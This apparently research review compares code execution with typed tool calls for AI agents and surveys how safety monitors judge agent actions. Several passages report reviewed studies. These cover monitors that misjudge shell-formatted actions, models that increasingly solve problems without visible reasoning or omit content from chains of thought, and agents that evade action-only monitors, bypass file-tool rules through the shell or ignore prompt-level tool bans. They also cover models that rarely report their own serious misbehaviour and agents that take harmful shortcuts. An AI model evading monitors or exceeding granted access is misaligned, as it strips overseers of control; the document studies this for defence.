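With its usual tools, Claude Code changes a line by sending the file's name, the old text and the new text. The code-only agent has to write a program that makes the same change, perhaps like this:

```
from pathlib import Path
p = Path("config.py")
s = p.read_text()
assert s.count("TIMEOUT = 30") == 1
p.write_text(s.replace("TIMEOUT = 30", "TIMEOUT = 60"))
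```

Yang and colleagues call this extra work edit friction. On repository tasks, Claude Code's total output grew more when its edits required more additional text (the rank correlation was 0.49). But they estimate that about 4,000 of the extra output tokens per task would have remained even without any edits, so edit friction explains only part of the increase. Edit friction also matters for oversight, because a harness can display an ordinary edit as a before-and-after comparison, but a reviewer has to work out a scripted edit from the script.

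Claude Code also spent heavily on tasks it couldn't solve. On the 49 repository tasks that it usually passed with every tool set, the code-only version cost only 4.1% more. Most of the gap therefore came from the other tasks, where the agent often kept working on an attempt that would fail. A few tasks had a large effect. The code-only version cost at most about 10 cents more on three quarters of the repository tasks, but $2.33 more on one. The overall 14.4% difference wasn't significant, so this only shows where any real effect would come from.

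Codex saved money by batching several operations into one call. On repository tasks, it made 17.1 tool calls per run with code only and 22.9 with the full set of tools. While working on the documentation program Sphinx, for example, it sent three separate commands at once when it had its usual tools, but put the same three lookups into one script when it had only `execute_code`.

The scripts also limited how much text came back. In a Django task, the full-set agent ran a broad keyword search that returned 40,154 characters, the tool's limit. The code-only agent searched a smaller area and received 1,514 characters. Typical results were about the same length under both arrangements, but the longest ones were less than half as long with code only. The model has to process each result again on every later turn.

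A single entry point doesn't reliably leave an overseer with fewer things to review. If a person had to approve each call, batching would cut Codex's approval requests by about a quarter, but each request would contain more operations. Claude Code would send slightly more requests, 30.1 per run instead of 27.9.

### What the equal pass rates can't show

The agents kept all their authority. Yang and colleagues ran them with permission prompts, sandboxes and approval steps switched off, and the single tool could run any Python or Bash command. That tool corresponds to the raw shell in the log-cleaning example, not to the executor with two permitted functions. The full set of tools also included a shell, so every version of the agent could write and run any program. It would have been surprising if an agent with the same access and language had solved far fewer tasks.

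The Codex results also depend on the agent following instructions. Yang and colleagues could disable Claude Code's tools at launch, but Codex had no such setting, so they told it in the prompt not to use its editing tool. Their audit of 110 logs from repository tasks found four uses of the forbidden tool in code-only runs and seven in bash-only runs, compared with 344 in runs with the full set of tools. Codex seems to have mostly complied, although the audit couldn't detect equivalent edits made through the shell. An instruction like this is good enough for a cost experiment, but it provides no security against an agent that ignores it.

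The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the pass rates are equal. With about 100 tasks per comparison, a real loss of two or three percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues wrote the computation tasks themselves, and all of the tasks use Python, so systems programming and very long projects remain untested.

### Function calls written as Python

Code suits coding agents because their work already consists of files and programs. Patel and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether models can also use code for jobs that typed calls were designed for. They took 309 entries from BFCL v4, a standard function-calling benchmark. Each entry contains a request, some available functions and the calls a correct answer should make. Five Anthropic models and nine OpenAI models answered once with JSON calls and once with a Python script.

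Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained the most, at 10.6 points each. One of them, GPT-5.6-Sol, rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code. The much older GPT-4o scored 81.9% with JSON, so GPT-5.6-Sol's gain may be due as much to a weakness with JSON as to a strength with code. Most of the other gains were smaller than five points, which is about the margin of error for a single model.

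The remaining three models did much worse with code. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1% and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. Despite a warning in the prompt, they typed the two characters `\n` where a script needed an actual line break, so every script longer than one line failed with a syntax error. Because of these losses, the average across all 14 models was slightly lower for code (77.0%) than for JSON (78.6%), even though the other 11 models did as well or better with code.

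The test harness stopped after the first script ran, so a model never received its error message and had no chance to correct such mistakes. An agent in real use would receive the message and could try again. Still, a company that moves a small, cheap model to a code-only interface could lose a quarter of its successful calls to a recurring formatting error, so it should test for this first.

Code did worst on requests that needed several independent calls. In two such categories, average accuracy fell from 85.5% to 71.4%. The line-break problem accounts for part of the loss, since a script with several calls usually has several lines, and the gap narrows when the three models are excluded. Code did better in a category of real users' requests with several functions to choose from, scoring 83.0% against 73.1%.

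A separate test with many more parallel calls gave different results. Claude Sonnet 5 could list up to 70 JSON calls in one response without missing any. Its accuracy dropped to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100, while a script with a loop handled all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol also handled 100 JSON calls, so the limit depends on the model and isn't inherent to JSON. Code also cost less than JSON above about 26 calls, and the forty deletions in the log-cleaning task would exceed that number.

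The functions in this benchmark are stubs that only return the arguments they receive. This matters most when one call depends on the result of another. In one example, the model has to compute the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then find the perimeter of a square whose side has that length. The stub doesn't compute the circumference, so the script calls it only to record the call and computes 2π × 7 itself. A model can't work out a customer's account balance or the names of old log files this way. Patel and colleagues measured whether models can write correct calls as code, but not whether they can write programs that handle whatever a real tool returns.

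### Programs that have to handle real results

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with a simulated company whose 42 tools covered billing, chat, logs, deployments and similar services. The tools returned data and changed the company's records, and a checker inspected those records after each task. Three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks, first with ordinary MCP calls and then in code mode, where they could search for tools and run scripts that used them. Rai registered the main hypotheses and the analysis plan before running these tests.

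| Model | Success, typed calls | Success, code mode | Tokens per task, typed calls | Tokens per task, code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Both interfaces in this comparison use the same simulated services, so it is closer than Yang and colleagues' comparison to the choice between typed tools and an executor with permitted functions. Code mode was clearly better for Qwen and Nemotron. Gemma's small gain could be chance, and its typical task took slightly longer with code.

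The results depended heavily on how the functions were documented. In code mode, each function's description included a hint about what it returned, such as whether the result was a list or a dictionary and which fields it had. When Rai removed these hints, Gemma's success rate fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, so both did worse than with typed calls. Qwen's success rate fell by less than two points.

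This may be because an agent that makes one call at a time can look at each result before it writes the next, while a program has to process results that the model hasn't seen. For example, if `list_logs` returned a dictionary with the logs under the key `items`, a script that looped over the result directly would go through the dictionary's keys and find no logs. A strong model may guess the format or recover from the error, while a weaker one uses up its three permitted attempts.

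Rai wrote the hints by hand and tuned them on practice tasks, so they may be better than those a typical MCP server provides. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and the simulated tools answered instantly. In another controlled comparison, Felendler and colleagues also found savings in tokens and time, though Rai notes that they found a larger attack surface as well.

### Where the token savings come from

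Rai's savings of 70–90% and the vendors' 98–99% are much larger than the 25% reduction in input tokens that Yang and colleagues measured for Codex on repository tasks, mainly because code replaced different sets of tools. A coding agent has a handful of built-in tools with short descriptions. An agent connected to many MCP servers may have to include hundreds of descriptions in its context on every turn, and code mode lets it look up only the ones it needs.

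The effect grows with the number of tools. Rai added unrelated tools to the simulated company and gave Qwen ten tasks at each size. With 200 tools, typed calls used about 148,000 tokens per task and code mode about 7,800. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fit into the model's input and every task with typed calls failed, while code mode still completed nine of the ten. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the typed-call failures don't depend on the choice of tasks, because the tool descriptions alone were too long.

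An engineer can get part of this saving without code mode. In another of Rai's conditions, a small model read the task and chose a few relevant tools, which the agent used through ordinary typed calls. This cut tokens by 38–52%, counting those the small model used. Nemotron's success rose from 36.1% to 56.3%, as much as it gained from code mode, while the other two models showed no significant overall benefit. A company that wants typed calls for monitoring can therefore avoid much of the extra cost by showing the agent fewer tools.

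The rest of the saving comes from not having the model read intermediate results. For example, a script can fetch a thousand log entries, count the errors and return only the count. If the company wants a monitoring model to review those entries, it will have to pay for the tokens that model reads.

For short jobs, code can use more tokens than JSON. In Patel and colleagues' tests with dependent calls, code used 1.5 times as many input tokens because every prompt included instructions for writing scripts.

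### Merging tools without changing what they can do

All of these experiments change several things at once. Code mode replaces many entry points with one or two, but it also gives the agent loops and variables, hides intermediate results and changes how the agent finds its tools. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, came closest to testing the number of entry points alone.

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, developed at Apple, contains 258 scenarios in which a user shares photos, documents or screenshots and the agent acts in 16 simulated apps. The full version has 511 tools. They also built versions with 276, 165 and 30 tools, in which larger tools covered the same functions and produced the same changes in the apps. The success rate varied slightly between versions, with no clear pattern.

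The average number of steps did change. Going from 511 tools to 30 lowered it from 27.8 to 23.3 for GPT-5.4 but raised it from 50.4 to 61.4 for Qwen 3.5. A smaller set of tools is easier to search, but each tool takes more complicated arguments, and models may differ in whether they find searching or writing the arguments harder.

This fits the expectation from security theory that merging entry points changes little when everything behind them stays the same, although Ma and colleagues measured task success, not harm or detection. The benchmark may also be insensitive to tool design. Even the best model completed fewer than half of the scenarios, and about half of the strongest models' failures came from misreading an image, which no arrangement of tools would fix.

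Ma and colleagues separately compared code with structured tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.7 points higher with code, a large Qwen model 6.6 points higher, and GPT-5.4 only 1.2 points higher. Kimi 2.6 did better with tool calls. The tool-call version also included a tool for running code, so once again every agent had access to a general programming language.

### Restricting the language or the authority

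Only a few ablations restrict the agent's language or its authority, and they are less tidy than the comparisons of tool sets.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a harness that accepts only programs written in a restricted form of the language Scala. To open a file or use the network, a program needs a capability, an object that the harness supplies and the program can't forge. The compiler tracks where each capability goes and rejects a program that might misuse one. For instance, a function that processes secret data can't print it or send it anywhere. The agent can still write loops and calculations freely, but the compiler can establish some facts about a program's effects before it runs.

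The first test of TACIT simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with restricted Scala than with ordinary tool calls. Few models have had much of this experimental form of Scala in their training data, but at most 8% of the three models' programs needed another attempt, and one or two retries were usually enough. The agents could read the compiler's error messages, unlike the models that failed on line breaks in Patel and colleagues' benchmark.

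However, these agents had moved from single calls to programs, so their language had become more expressive despite the compiler's restrictions. A test on software repairs comes closer to measuring how much the restrictions reduce success, because ordinary coding agents already work with a shell. MiniMax M2.5 solved 43.3% of 300 tasks with its usual tools and 41.7% with TACIT, a difference of five tasks. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model on one benchmark. The test also didn't include a version with unrestricted Scala, so nobody can separate the effect of the compiler's rules from the effect of switching languages.

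*Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, compared different levels of access by giving three models three attempts at each of 15 code-breaking puzzles. The models succeeded in 43.0% of attempts with a Python session limited to the standard library, and in 39.3% when they could also use the internet and install any software.

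More access seems to have distracted the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 40.0% to 24.4%. Its logs contain failed installations that used up the five minutes allowed for each puzzle. A version of Grok 4.1 built for longer reasoning improved from 48.9% to 53.3%. The success rate on one puzzle rose from 11% to 89% across the three models, because an installed package could find prime numbers that the models otherwise had to search for with their own code. A restriction that doesn't lower average success can still rule out the best way to solve a particular task.

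Iordache's models also tried the puzzles without running code, and succeeded in only 5.2% of attempts. This shows how much an agent can lose when nothing replaces the programs it would have written. It doesn't show that typed tools would do as badly, because these models had no tools for calculation at all.

Like the Codex experiment, the thesis imposed its limits through prompts, so the models could probably have installed software in the restricted condition by ignoring their instructions. The difference of 3.7 points is also only five of 135 attempts. Enforced rules can reduce success much more. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18 of 21 workplace-messaging tasks, but only 10 when rules restricted its actions after it had read untrusted data.

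### When narrowing is nearly free

Reducing the number of entry points barely lowers task success if the agent keeps its access and can still write programs. The model must be able to write working multi-line code, as most recent models can, and it needs information about what other tools return if its programs use them. Weaker models can lose 20 or more points if either condition is not met. Agents that mainly edit files may still benefit from a separate editing tool beside the code executor, because edits accounted for the growth in Claude Code's output and a typed edit is easy to review.

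The form of narrowing that hurts an agent's performance least should also, in theory, give the least control. Cutting the agent's authority should protect the company more, but how much it hurts performance depends on whether the agent's tasks need what the engineer removes. Taking internet access away from an agent that solves puzzles in Python may do no harm, while a rule that blocks messages after the agent reads untrusted text can stop a messaging agent from doing much of its job. A company therefore has to measure the effect on its own tasks rather than rely on a published average.

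When an agent has the same authority either way, it often performs worse with typed calls than with code. In Rai's experiment, typed calls used three to ten times as many tokens, and two of the three models had task completion rates 13 to 19 percentage points lower with them. A company that chose typed calls for the sake of oversight would need evidence that its monitors judge them considerably better than programs to justify these losses.

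## Tests of whether monitors read code as well as typed calls

Until recently, researchers mostly tested monitors on neat JSON calls, although many coding agents act through a shell or a Python tool. In October 2026, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, took actions that other researchers had already labelled harmful or harmless, rewrote each one as code, and checked whether eleven monitors changed their verdicts. (The eleven include a version of Google's Gemini that couldn't see the user's request.)

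### One action in four forms

Each test case contains a user's request, the history of the session, the available tools and the action that the agent wants to take next. The action comes with a "Thought", a short passage in which the agent gives its reason. The monitor has to decide whether to block the action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept the request, the history and the Thought, and changed only how the action was written. Their rules would turn one deletion from the log-cleaning task into something like this:

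```
Typed call   delete_file
             {"path": "/var/log/app/access.log.37"}

Python       execute_python
             {"code": "delete_file(path='/var/log/app/access.log.37')"}

Shell        execute_bash
             {"command": "delete_file --path /var/log/app/access.log.37"}

Prose        I will now delete the file /var/log/app/access.log.37.
```

An ordinary program wrote the Python and shell versions, then parsed each one back and compared the tool name and arguments with the original. The program could convert the argument format in 6,764 of the collection's 7,182 cases, and all of those passed the check. The original labels still apply to them because the action would do the same thing in each form.

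Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the prose versions, which had to include every argument word for word. No simple parser can turn an English sentence back into a call, so another model tried to recover the call from each sentence, and a third model reviewed the failures.

The main cases come from two benchmarks. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and hides prompt injections in what the tools return. It has 97 user tasks, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), and its strongest attack is a message that pretends to come from the user. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake picture of two politicians shaking hands. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used 1,220 actions from AgentDojo, 352 of them harmful, and 718 from AgentHarm, 512 of them harmful. A monitor can often recognise a harmful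 AgentDojo action from the injected instruction earlier in the session, whatever the action looks like. In AgentHarm, it has to judge the request and the call themselves.

Models can also give different verdicts on the same input, so the experiment needed placebos. One placebo added a space after the action. Another added the Python tool to the list of available tools but left the action as a typed call. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted how many verdicts changed under the matching placebo and subtracted that from the number that changed when they rewrote the action. For Llama 4 Maverick, listing the extra tool alone raised the share of harmful AgentDojo actions it caught by 3.7 percentage points. Without a placebo, that increase would have looked like an effect of the code.

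### Which monitors changed their verdicts

The format barely affected the verdicts of the two frontier models in the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each of the 1,220 AgentDojo actions the same verdict whether it was written as a typed call, Python or a shell command. Of the 352 harmful actions, Claude Sonnet 5 missed one in Python and one in shell that it had caught as typed calls. The largest change in either model's error rates was 3.4 percentage points, in Gemini's false positives on AgentHarm, or about seven of 206 harmless actions.

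The results were very different for specialised monitors, which are small models trained to judge agents. Four of the five blocked far more harmless actions when the agent used shell commands. The table gives the AgentDojo results, with changes in percentage points from the typed-call version.

| Monitor | Harmless typed calls blocked | Change with Python | Change with shell | Change in harmful actions blocked, shell |
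|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
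| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose from 7.8% with typed calls to 29% with shell commands. Of the 868 harmless AgentDojo actions in this test, it blocked about 68 as typed calls and about 252 as shell commands. It blocked 196 actions only as shell commands and about 12 only as typed calls. The higher rate would badly disrupt a long task. If each verdict were independent, an agent would get through ten harmless actions without a block 44% of the time with typed calls, but only 3% with shell commands.

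The average of TS-Guard's accuracy on harmful actions and its accuracy on harmless ones fell from 90.3% to 82.9%, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that it became worse at telling the two apart. But it also caught more of the harmful actions, so it may partly have become more likely to flag any action. In that case, a company could recover some of the lost accuracy by raising the threshold for blocking. The experiment used only one threshold, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

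The effect was even larger on ASB, a third benchmark and the one that suits TS-Guard best, where the monitor's false-positive rate rose by 37.8 points. TS-Guard's developers trained it on JSON calls, so unfamiliar syntax is an obvious possible cause. But StepGuard, a newer monitor from the same group, was also trained on JSON calls, and its results barely changed. Its training data included cases with the same context but different actions, which may have taught it to focus on what an action does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had only five specialised monitors to compare, so they couldn't establish which difference mattered.

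The large shifts for Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent deserve less weight because their developers designed them to judge plans or whole sessions, and they already did poorly on single typed calls. AgentDoG, for example, blocked 63% of harmless typed calls. A monitor can also give consistent verdicts across formats and still be inaccurate. Qwen's verdicts hardly depended on the format, but it blocked about a third of harmless AgentDojo actions in every version.

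Prose had the smallest effect. For each of the seven monitors that accept free text, it changed verdicts at most three percentage points more often than the placebo did, so a monitor can handle input that doesn't look like JSON. The other four monitors need a tool name and arguments, so they can't process prose.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, offer a possible reason why specialised models are so sensitive. They argue that an action is harmful when it exceeds the authority the user granted, and that this authority doesn't appear in the text a model reads. Training a model on examples labelled "safe" and "attack" can therefore teach it only surface patterns. In one experiment they cite, a single word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. This account fits the four monitors that reacted to shell syntax well.

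Gemini's results fit Li and Zhao's argument less well. Using only text, Gemini caught 98% of harmful AgentDojo actions and blocked 1% of harmless ones. A strong model can evidently infer what the user wanted from the request and session history, at least when the injected instruction is visible. Li and Zhao's argument is stronger for cases where an agent does what the user asked but uses more access than it needs, because a harmless request doesn't reveal the excess access.

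### Why the parser works only for simple calls

Demirkiran and Ernstberger fix the format problem in their own test with a parser of about forty lines, which turns each Python or shell version back into the typed call before the monitor sees it. The monitor then receives the same input it would get from an agent with typed tools, so it gives the same verdict. For a company that runs TS-Guard on simple calls like these, the parser would lower the false positive rate by 21 points with very little extra work.

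The parser succeeds because each string contains one tool name and all of its arguments. Most programs that agents write aren't like that. The DADL program that looped through old logs, for example, contains a deletion but no log name for the parser to restore. A command such as `python cleanup.py` contains even less information. To judge it, a monitor would need the contents of `cleanup.py` when it runs, and the agent may have written that file twenty steps earlier or downloaded it. A better parser could handle more cases, but by Rice's theorem, no parser can determine the effects of every program.

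In code mode, the monitor can check the inner calls instead, but a raw shell has no inner calls. The test's shell commands also keep the original tool names, whereas an agent with a real shell would delete the file with `rm`. So the monitors in the experiment didn't have to know what any Unix command does, or notice when a harmless-looking option changes its effect.

ToolRosetta therefore shows that frontier monitors lose at most a few points when a single call is written as code in one standard style. The experiment contains no loops, variables or outside scripts, which could lower their scores much more. It does not test the prediction from security theory that monitors will find programs harder to judge than typed calls as the programs get more complicated.

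Demirkiran and Ernstberger found no earlier benchmark that varied how the same action is written. Chen and colleagues came closest, earlier in 2026. They observed that monitors that handle structured data well also tend to judge tool calls well, but they didn't vary the format. No one appears to have run the obvious next experiment, in which a monitor judges the same harmful plan once as a program and once as a series of calls.

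Pramod and colleagues provide indirect evidence about one half of that comparison, the long series of calls. They built about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. In others, a tool result contains a prompt injection. The researchers tested 17 arrangements of monitors, which differed in how much of the transcript they received and what they had to judge.

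Monitors received scores for how well they separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the split-up requests and 0.99 on prompt injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on prompt injections. This result favors monitoring the agent's actions, whatever form they take.

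The scores don't reflect when a monitor raises the alarm, however. In one transcript, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords from the replies and emails them to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would count as a success under the usual scoring, even though the attacker would already have the passwords. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only for alarms raised after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the attack was complete. By that standard, every monitor did poorly on the split-up requests.

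A long series of typed calls is thus hard to monitor in its own way, even if each call is easy to read. A program would show the monitor more of the plan at once, but Pramod and colleagues cite Arike and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors often do better when they see less. The transcripts came from a simulation in which one Gemma model wrote both the agent's messages and most of the tools' replies, so the exact scores may not carry over to real agents.

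### What the agent's stated reason contributes

A monitor can use more than the action itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also removed the Thought from each case and left the typed call unchanged. For most of the general-purpose models, removing the Thought changed more verdicts than rewriting the call as a shell command. It changed 8.7% of Llama's AgentDojo verdicts beyond the placebo level, compared with 2.6% for the shell version.

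The effect of removing the Thought depended on the monitor. Claude's false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points, and it caught as many harmful actions as before. The Thoughts in that benchmark sometimes repeat the injected instruction, which seems to have led Claude to block harmless actions. Llama, Nemotron and AgentDoG blocked more harmless actions without the Thought, by 3.6, 5.0 and 11.9 points, perhaps because a stated reason had led them to allow those actions. StepGuard changed no more AgentDojo verdicts than it did with the placebo.

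The version of Gemini without the user's request helps to explain what a Thought is good for. On AgentHarm, it caught 4.4 points fewer harmful actions once the Thought was gone too. Gemini with the request lost nothing. The Thought had apparently been telling the monitor what the user wanted, and it was redundant when the monitor could read the request itself. (Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran this check only on Gemini.)

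This is useful information if the agent is honest. The experiment removed Thoughts but didn't replace them with misleading ones. An agent that wanted to delete the wrong files could easily write that it was clearing out old logs. Companies that rely on a stated reason should at least give the monitor the original request, so that it can compare the two.

### Visible reasoning is becoming less reliable

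Many models also work through the problem in a much longer text, called a chain of thought, before they act. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one advanced model to review another's actions and reasoning.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, found that monitors that read chains of thought outperform monitors limited to actions in practical settings, and that longer chains are usually more informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes one test in which researchers change the agent's environment, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can find evidence in the reasoning that the change affected the agent's behaviour. The agent may take the same final action for several different reasons, so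 a monitor that reads only the action would have little evidence of whether the change had an effect.

Comparisons between agents need some care. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR measured how many runs escaped detection with the reasoning trace shown or hidden. METR notes that hiding the trace puts older models at a disadvantage, since a model without separate reasoning has to do all of its work in text the monitor can see.

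The advantage of reading the chain of thought depends on the model needing written reasoning for hard tasks and having limited control over what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little such control, and treated this as reassuring.

The outlook was worse by November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined how each stage of development affects models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their control over the reasoning they do write. The first ability improved when initial training made models better at predicting text, and when developers made certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. Wang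 and colleagues regard both measures as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. The link with text prediction is awkward for developers because better prediction is one of their main goals. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks all the leading companies to publish how text prediction relates to problem-solving without written reasoning in their own models.

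AISI reached a similar conclusion from its tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps, while the best result from earlier models was about six minutes.

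Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI observed this only when it told the models to leave content out, so the result doesn't show how often they do it in ordinary use. AISI also found that, compared with earlier models, recent models more often evade monitors that see only their actions.

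Some companies may not get the reasoning at all. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Astra's model card, which describes the model and its safety tests. According to the card, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries on long simulated cyber tasks were missing from what AISI received through the ordinary user interface. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret, but thought it was too early to call this a trend.

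Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that makes a model's reasoning more informative about what it will do. A model trained against a particular monitor might learn to evade it, but this method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts. The training substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict the behaviour of unmodified models on three benchmarks.

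Asking agents to report on themselves looks much less promising. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models typed tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The tests covered three kinds of misbehaviour, including giving in to a misleading hint and exploiting a leaked answer. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. Requiring or rewarding use of the tools produced many more reports, but almost all concerned minor cases, and no model ever reported a severe one. A typed tool with labelled fields for the type and severity of misbehaviour is easy for a monitor to read, but it is of little use if the agent doesn't call it in serious cases.

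If monitors learn less from an agent's reasoning, they will depend more on its actions, and the choice between code and typed calls will matter more. Code can make some of the agent's logic readable, but it doesn't force the agent to reveal that logic. The agent could write a rule that selects old logs, but it could also choose the files without stating how and write a program that contains only a list of forty names.

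## Tests of monitors that see effects and stated purposes

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove a project's build files and compile it again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one workspace, this command deletes only the folder `build/`, which the compiler will recreate. In another, it deletes the source code and the project's version history. The two workspaces have different Makefiles, the files of instructions that `make` reads when it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use this example to argue that a monitor should judge what a command does in the current workspace, which may not be clear from the command's text.

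The harness can determine a command's effects by running it in a sandbox and recording what changes. A single execution channel makes this convenient because every program the agent starts goes through one place where an engineer can add the recording.

### What rules on command text miss

Many harnesses already screen shell commands with rules. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an advanced checker that parses a command without running it, undoes simple disguises such as encoded text, and gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. The scores for the type of operation, the paths the command touches and its resemblance to known attacks each have a weight of 0.3, and the score for its structure has a weight of 0.1. CARE adds the weighted scores, allows commands with totals below 0.15 and blocks those with totals of 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks commands with strong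 evidence against them and sends the rest to a language model. One command in the paper, which sets a script to run when the shell exits, scores 0.6 for its type of operation and zero on everything else. Its total is 0.18, so it goes to the language model, which blocks it.

On 549 test commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the harmless ones, taking 2.3 milliseconds on average. If 100 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, it would stop about 76 of them, along with about 90 harmless ones. This is useful for such a fast check, but CARE does not read the Makefile.

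Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found the same weakness in real use. They studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and 52 involved filters that judged a command's text instead of its effects. A filter that blocks `rm`, for example, doesn't stop Python's `os.remove`. In 77 reports, agents could use the shell to get around rules that applied only to the harness's typed file tools. An agent that couldn't open a file with the reading tool could print it with `cat`.

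### Recording what a program does

A program must make a system call to the operating system whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. Software outside the agent can record these calls. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more these records reveal than the agent's own log. In its example, an attacker has added a script, `sync_cache.sh`, to a package of instructions for checking citations. The agent's log contains one successful call to the script, while the system calls show the script opening a private key and connecting to an outside server.

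AgentSpy applies fixed rules to these records, such as "never open a private key", so it doesn't need a language model to interpret them. Its general rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no alarms in 50 harmless runs. Recording didn't significantly slow the agent down. But AgentSpy is designed for auditing, so it lets an attack finish in an isolated machine. Blocking harm in a real workspace also requires a way to undo it.

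### Running a command before approving it

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, handles each shell command as follows:

1. The harness takes a snapshot of the container that holds the agent's workspace.
2. It runs the command with the network disabled, records the system calls and withholds the output from the agent.
3. Ordinary software condenses the record into a short effects report.
4. A language model, the approver, reads the user's task, the session history, the command and the report. It then allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
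5. If the approver allows the command, the harness keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, the harness restores the snapshot and gives the agent only the reason.

The effects report lists lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes the text that changed. It also links output and connections to files the same process had read earlier. In one case, the agent ran `check-deps.py`, a script that supposedly checked the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a file of credentials and then tried to connect to outside addresses. The approver blocked it based on a 3.4 KB report, while the full record was 165 KB.

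Caper makes some reads reversible by withholding a command's output from the agent. The program may read a secret, but the agent never receives it if the approver blocks the command. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can't unread a secret, so their system asks the user before a program opens a sensitive file.

Rollback also relaxes one of the limits on Schneider's monitors, which have to stop a program before its first forbidden step. Caper can wait until the command has finished and judge the overall result. But rollback helps only if something detects the harm. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes an earlier system that restores its snapshot when a command reports an error, so it would not undo the damage if a script damaged a file and then finished normally.

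### Two benchmarks with less obvious harm

SABER, by Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), puts an agent in a software project with an ordinary-looking request. In some tasks, the project contains malicious instructions. Others have no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the rest, files in the workspace show that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe. The benchmark evaluates the agent by the commands it ran and the changes it made. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 13 models tested but still caused harm in 54.7% of runs, excluding runs where it failed or refused unnecessarily.

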